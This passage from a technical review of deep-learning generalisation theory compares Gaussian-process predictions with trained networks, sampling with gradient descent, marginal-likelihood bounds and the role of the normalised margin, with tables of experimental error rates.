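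The table compares average test errors in experiments with a squared loss. The Adagrad run, which used a variant of SGD that adapts the step size for each weight, continued for 64 epochs after the network had fit the data. The ionosphere data set contains 301 training examples of radar measurements.

| Task | Optimiser | Gaussian process draws | Trained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, even or odd | SGD | 1.61% | 1.88% |
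| MNIST, even or odd | Adagrad | 1.61% | 1.53% |
| Ionosphere | Adam | 5.41% | 4.59% |
| MNIST, 20% of training labels random | SGD | 5.80% | 13.4% |

The two methods no longer agree in the last row. Functions that both found made up 99.3% of the probability under the Gaussian process but only 24.3% under training. Training thus found nearly all the functions probable under the Gaussian process, but most runs ended at improbable functions with more errors.

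Mingard and colleagues explain both results by the sizes of regions in weight space. With clean labels, some functions occupy regions many orders of magnitude larger than others, so an optimiser that starts at random is likely to end in a large region even if its path is biased. With noisy labels, the sizes differ less, and the optimiser's details matter more. They present this argument as heuristic, and it does not bound the gap between the two distributions.

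Correlations were also good for convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST and for a recurrent network on film reviews. Those experiments used the cross-entropy loss, which required estimating the Gaussian process probabilities with expectation propagation, and the agreement was looser. Agreement improved as the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images. An earlier paper, *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), reported a similar match for networks that learn a Boolean function, whose inputs and output are all 0 or 1.

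The Gaussian process has no batch size or learning rate, so it cannot predict their effects. When Mingard and colleagues trained with Adam and cross-entropy on MNIST, the average error was 1.13% with batches of 32, 2.20% with batches of 128 and 2.67% with batches of 512. Raising the learning rate fourfold at the largest batch size lowered the error to 2.14%. With a squared loss, larger batches gave lower errors. Mingard and colleagues argue that the prior accounts for why networks generalise at all, while the optimiser accounts for smaller differences between networks that already generalise. These differences can matter in practice, since the larger batches more than doubled the error with cross-entropy.

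### Later comparisons of sampling and training

In the comparison described earlier, Peleg and Hein found that gradient descent generalises better than random sampling, but they used very small training sets. Yang and colleagues reported in 2026 that, with much larger training sets, typical networks that fit the data generalise about as well as trained ones, or better. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026), Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko suggested that training set size explains the conflict, and tested sizes in between.

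Drawing random networks until one fits 600 images in ten classes would take far too long. Pakman and colleagues instead used networks in which each weight is +1 or −1, and estimated how many of them have each combination of training and test accuracy. They used Wang–Landau sampling, which moves through weight space by flipping a few weights at a time. Each time it reaches a combination, it makes that combination less likely to be visited again, until it visits all combinations equally often. They estimated how common each combination is from the accumulated adjustments. The longest run took 645 hours.

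The table shows their results for the smallest of three architectures. The sampling column gives the most common test accuracy among networks that fit every training image. The last column, calculated from their accuracies, is the error rate under sampling divided by the error rate under gradient descent.

| Data set | Training images | Sampling | Gradient descent | Gap in points | Ratio of error rates |
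|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 | 1.7 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 | 2.0 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 | 2.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 | 1.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 | 1.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 | 1.4 |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient-based training generally shrinks as the training set grows. The gap in error rate between sampled and trained networks, in percentage points, shrank between 30 and 300 training images in all their comparisons, but grew between 300 and 600 in four of twelve. The ratio of error rates shows a less clear trend, since on MNIST the sampled networks made 1.7 times as many errors as the trained ones at 30 images and 2.2 times as many at 600. At 600 images, all three architectures still had gaps of 5 to 14 points.

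Binary weights fix the Frobenius norm of every layer, so two networks with the same architecture differ in normalised margin only if they differ in raw margin. Comparing the raw margins of sampled and trained networks would show whether the remaining gap is associated with a larger margin. Pakman and colleagues report only accuracies.

Theorists also disagree about how SGD relates to sampling from the Bayesian posterior. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, model the late stage of SGD as diffusion through a porous material and conclude that, for reasonable hyperparameters, SGD settles locally into a tempered version of the posterior over weights, in which the training data count for more or less than usual. The result also depends on which regions SGD can reach. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) calls the claim that training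 samples from the posterior "likely false for real-world neural networks". A noisy variant of gradient descent would in principle sample from the posterior, but only in unrealistically long runs.

The Gaussian process account requires only that trained networks make errors about as often as typical draws do, so sampling need not be exact. The evidence supports similar error rates for clean labels and several thousand training images, but not for very small training sets or noisy labels.

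### Whether the bound follows the learning curve

The marginal-likelihood bound depends on the orthant probability P_Y, so comparing the bound with the error of trained networks also tests the prior. Valle-Pérez and Louis ran over 1,000 experiments to see whether the bound changes in the same way as the test error of networks trained with Adam or SGD. They varied the number of training examples, as well as the label corruption and pooling described in the previous section.

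The test error of deep networks often falls as n^(−α), where the exponent α depends mostly on the data set. Valle-Pérez and Louis measured α for their 19 architectures and five data sets, and also estimated it from the bound in two ways. One is the rate at which the bound falls with n. The other uses the ratio of the bound to the error, which is 1/(1 − α) by the theorem in the previous section, so a bound three times the error gives α = 2/3.

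Both estimates correlated well with the measured exponents. The exponents clustered by data set. One exception was the fully connected network, whose error fell at a noticeably different rate than the other architectures' error, and the bound reproduced this difference. The absolute values from the first method were inaccurate, which Valle-Pérez and Louis attribute to errors in expectation propagation.

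Comparisons between architectures were less conclusive. On 10,000 MNIST images, the bound closely followed the effect of adding layers to a convolutional network. With 15,000 images, it correlated with the test errors of modern architectures, including variants of ResNet and DenseNet. However, these errors differed so little that Valle-Pérez and Louis could not tell whether mismatches between the bound and the errors came from the theory or from the approximations used to compute P_Y.

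By the learning-curve identity in the previous section, the main term of the bound is roughly the average error of the Gaussian process as labels are added. These experiments therefore show that trained networks and their Gaussian processes have higher error on the same data sets and improve at similar rates, but not that the bound captures anything specific to the trained network. Zhang and Louis accept that one could read the bound as a measure of the Gaussian process's own performance.

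The attacked twin and the ordinary twin have the same P_Y (in its ten-class version) and the same bound on the 500 images they share, but very different test errors. Someone given only the trained network and those images therefore cannot tell from P_Y whether the network is typical.

### When hidden features change

The Gaussian process limit holds the number of examples n fixed while the width grows. Ariosto (2024) points out in *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks* that the two numbers are often similar in practice, so he studies a limit in which they grow together. He finds a link between deep networks in this regime and Student's t-processes. A Student's t-process is a Gaussian process whose overall scale is random, and its parameter ν, the degrees of freedom, is large when the process is nearly Gaussian.

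A random scale changes what a large margin does. Large outputs on the training points are evidence that the whole function has a large scale, so the function also varies more elsewhere. Take σ = 1, and write Q = YᵀK⁻¹Y for the squared norm of the kernel interpolator. The standard formula for conditioning a t-process leaves the mean at γC_1, but the noise now grows with γ. The ratio of signal to noise is the same as in a Gaussian process with margin

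γ × √((ν + n)/(ν + γ²Q))

This always increases with γ but never exceeds √((ν + n)/Q). For example, if ν and n are both 1,000 and Q is 200, margins of 1, 3, 10 and 100 act like margins of 1.3, 2.5, 3.1 and 3.2 in the Gaussian model. A larger margin still gives a more accurate classifier if the interpolator is good, but the gain levels off. Some noise remains at any margin, so averaging networks with very large margins would still help. In the experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, one large-margin network matched the vote of 501 others, which suggests that this ceiling was high on their task or that a t-process describes the networks poorly.

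A t-process leaves the shape of the kernel unchanged, and therefore also the interpolator. Features matter more when training changes which inputs the network treats as similar. The large-deviation theory of Papagiannouli and colleagues, described earlier, implies that the kernel starts to change roughly when (γ/σ^L)²Q/(2d) is no longer small, where d is the width.

For the ensembles of Farhang and colleagues, d is 2,048. At a margin of 0.1, the expression is Q/409,600, which is small unless Q is very large. At a margin of 10, it is above one half once Q exceeds about 20, which is very likely for 1,000 images. Plain ReLU lowers this threshold further. The small-margin networks are therefore probably close to the fixed-kernel model, but those with the largest margins probably are not.

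Once the kernel can change, Q is computed from the kernel of the current hidden features. With the hidden layers fixed, the smallest last layer that gives every training point a margin γ has a squared length proportional to γ²Q, so a network can reach a larger margin for given weight norms by learning features with a smaller Q. In the Gaussian model, a larger margin only brings the network closer to one fixed interpolator, but with learned features it can also lead to a different and possibly better classifier.

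These two views predict different errors at large margins. Test error should level off near that of the kernel interpolator if the kernel stays fixed, and fall below it if the network learns useful features. The networks of Bernstein and colleagues matched the interpolator, so they showed no benefit from learned features on that task. On the task that Wei and colleagues designed, however, any fixed-kernel classifier needs far more training examples to match the regularised network.

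Learned features can also make Q small for labels that have no pattern, as probably happened in the random-label network with a margin of 100. So the normalised margin can order networks by how well their features suit the training labels, but a better fit improves test accuracy only if those labels are related to new ones. In the Gaussian model, the fixed kernel provides that link. Finite-width theories would need assumptions about the data instead, and none of the results described here is such a theorem for ordinary training on natural images.

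### The range of the margin experiments

Only the two ensemble experiments tested how the margin affects the noise. Both trained fully connected networks, with widths of 1,000 or 2,048 and a squared-error loss, to separate even from odd MNIST digits. Bernstein and colleagues left other data sets and architectures to future work. The results are good evidence that, in this setting, networks with larger margins vary less and that averaging has the same effect as raising the margin.

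Valle-Pérez and Louis tested a different part of the account, using CIFAR-10 and networks as deep as DenseNet-121. They merged the classes into two and did not control the margin. Their results support the claim that the prior favours functions that suit image data, but do not show whether the margin explains differences between networks trained on that data.

The cross-entropy loss leaves different training points with different margins, so to apply the formula for the mean and variance, we would have to replace the label vector γY with the actual outputs on the training points. Two networks with the same smallest margin could then have different signals, and γ/σ^L alone would no longer determine the signal-to-noise ratio.

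Deep ensembles could be used to test the Gaussian process model at scale. An ensemble averages the predictions of several networks that share an architecture but were trained from different random starts, and engineers often use the disagreement between members to measure uncertainty. Farhang and colleagues point out that, under the model, members trained to a large normalised margin may converge to nearly the same function, so their disagreement would understate the uncertainty. If the model holds for large image classifiers, training them to larger normalised margins should reduce both their disagreement and the accuracy gained by averaging them. If the disagreement persisted at large margins, differences in learned features would be a likely cause.
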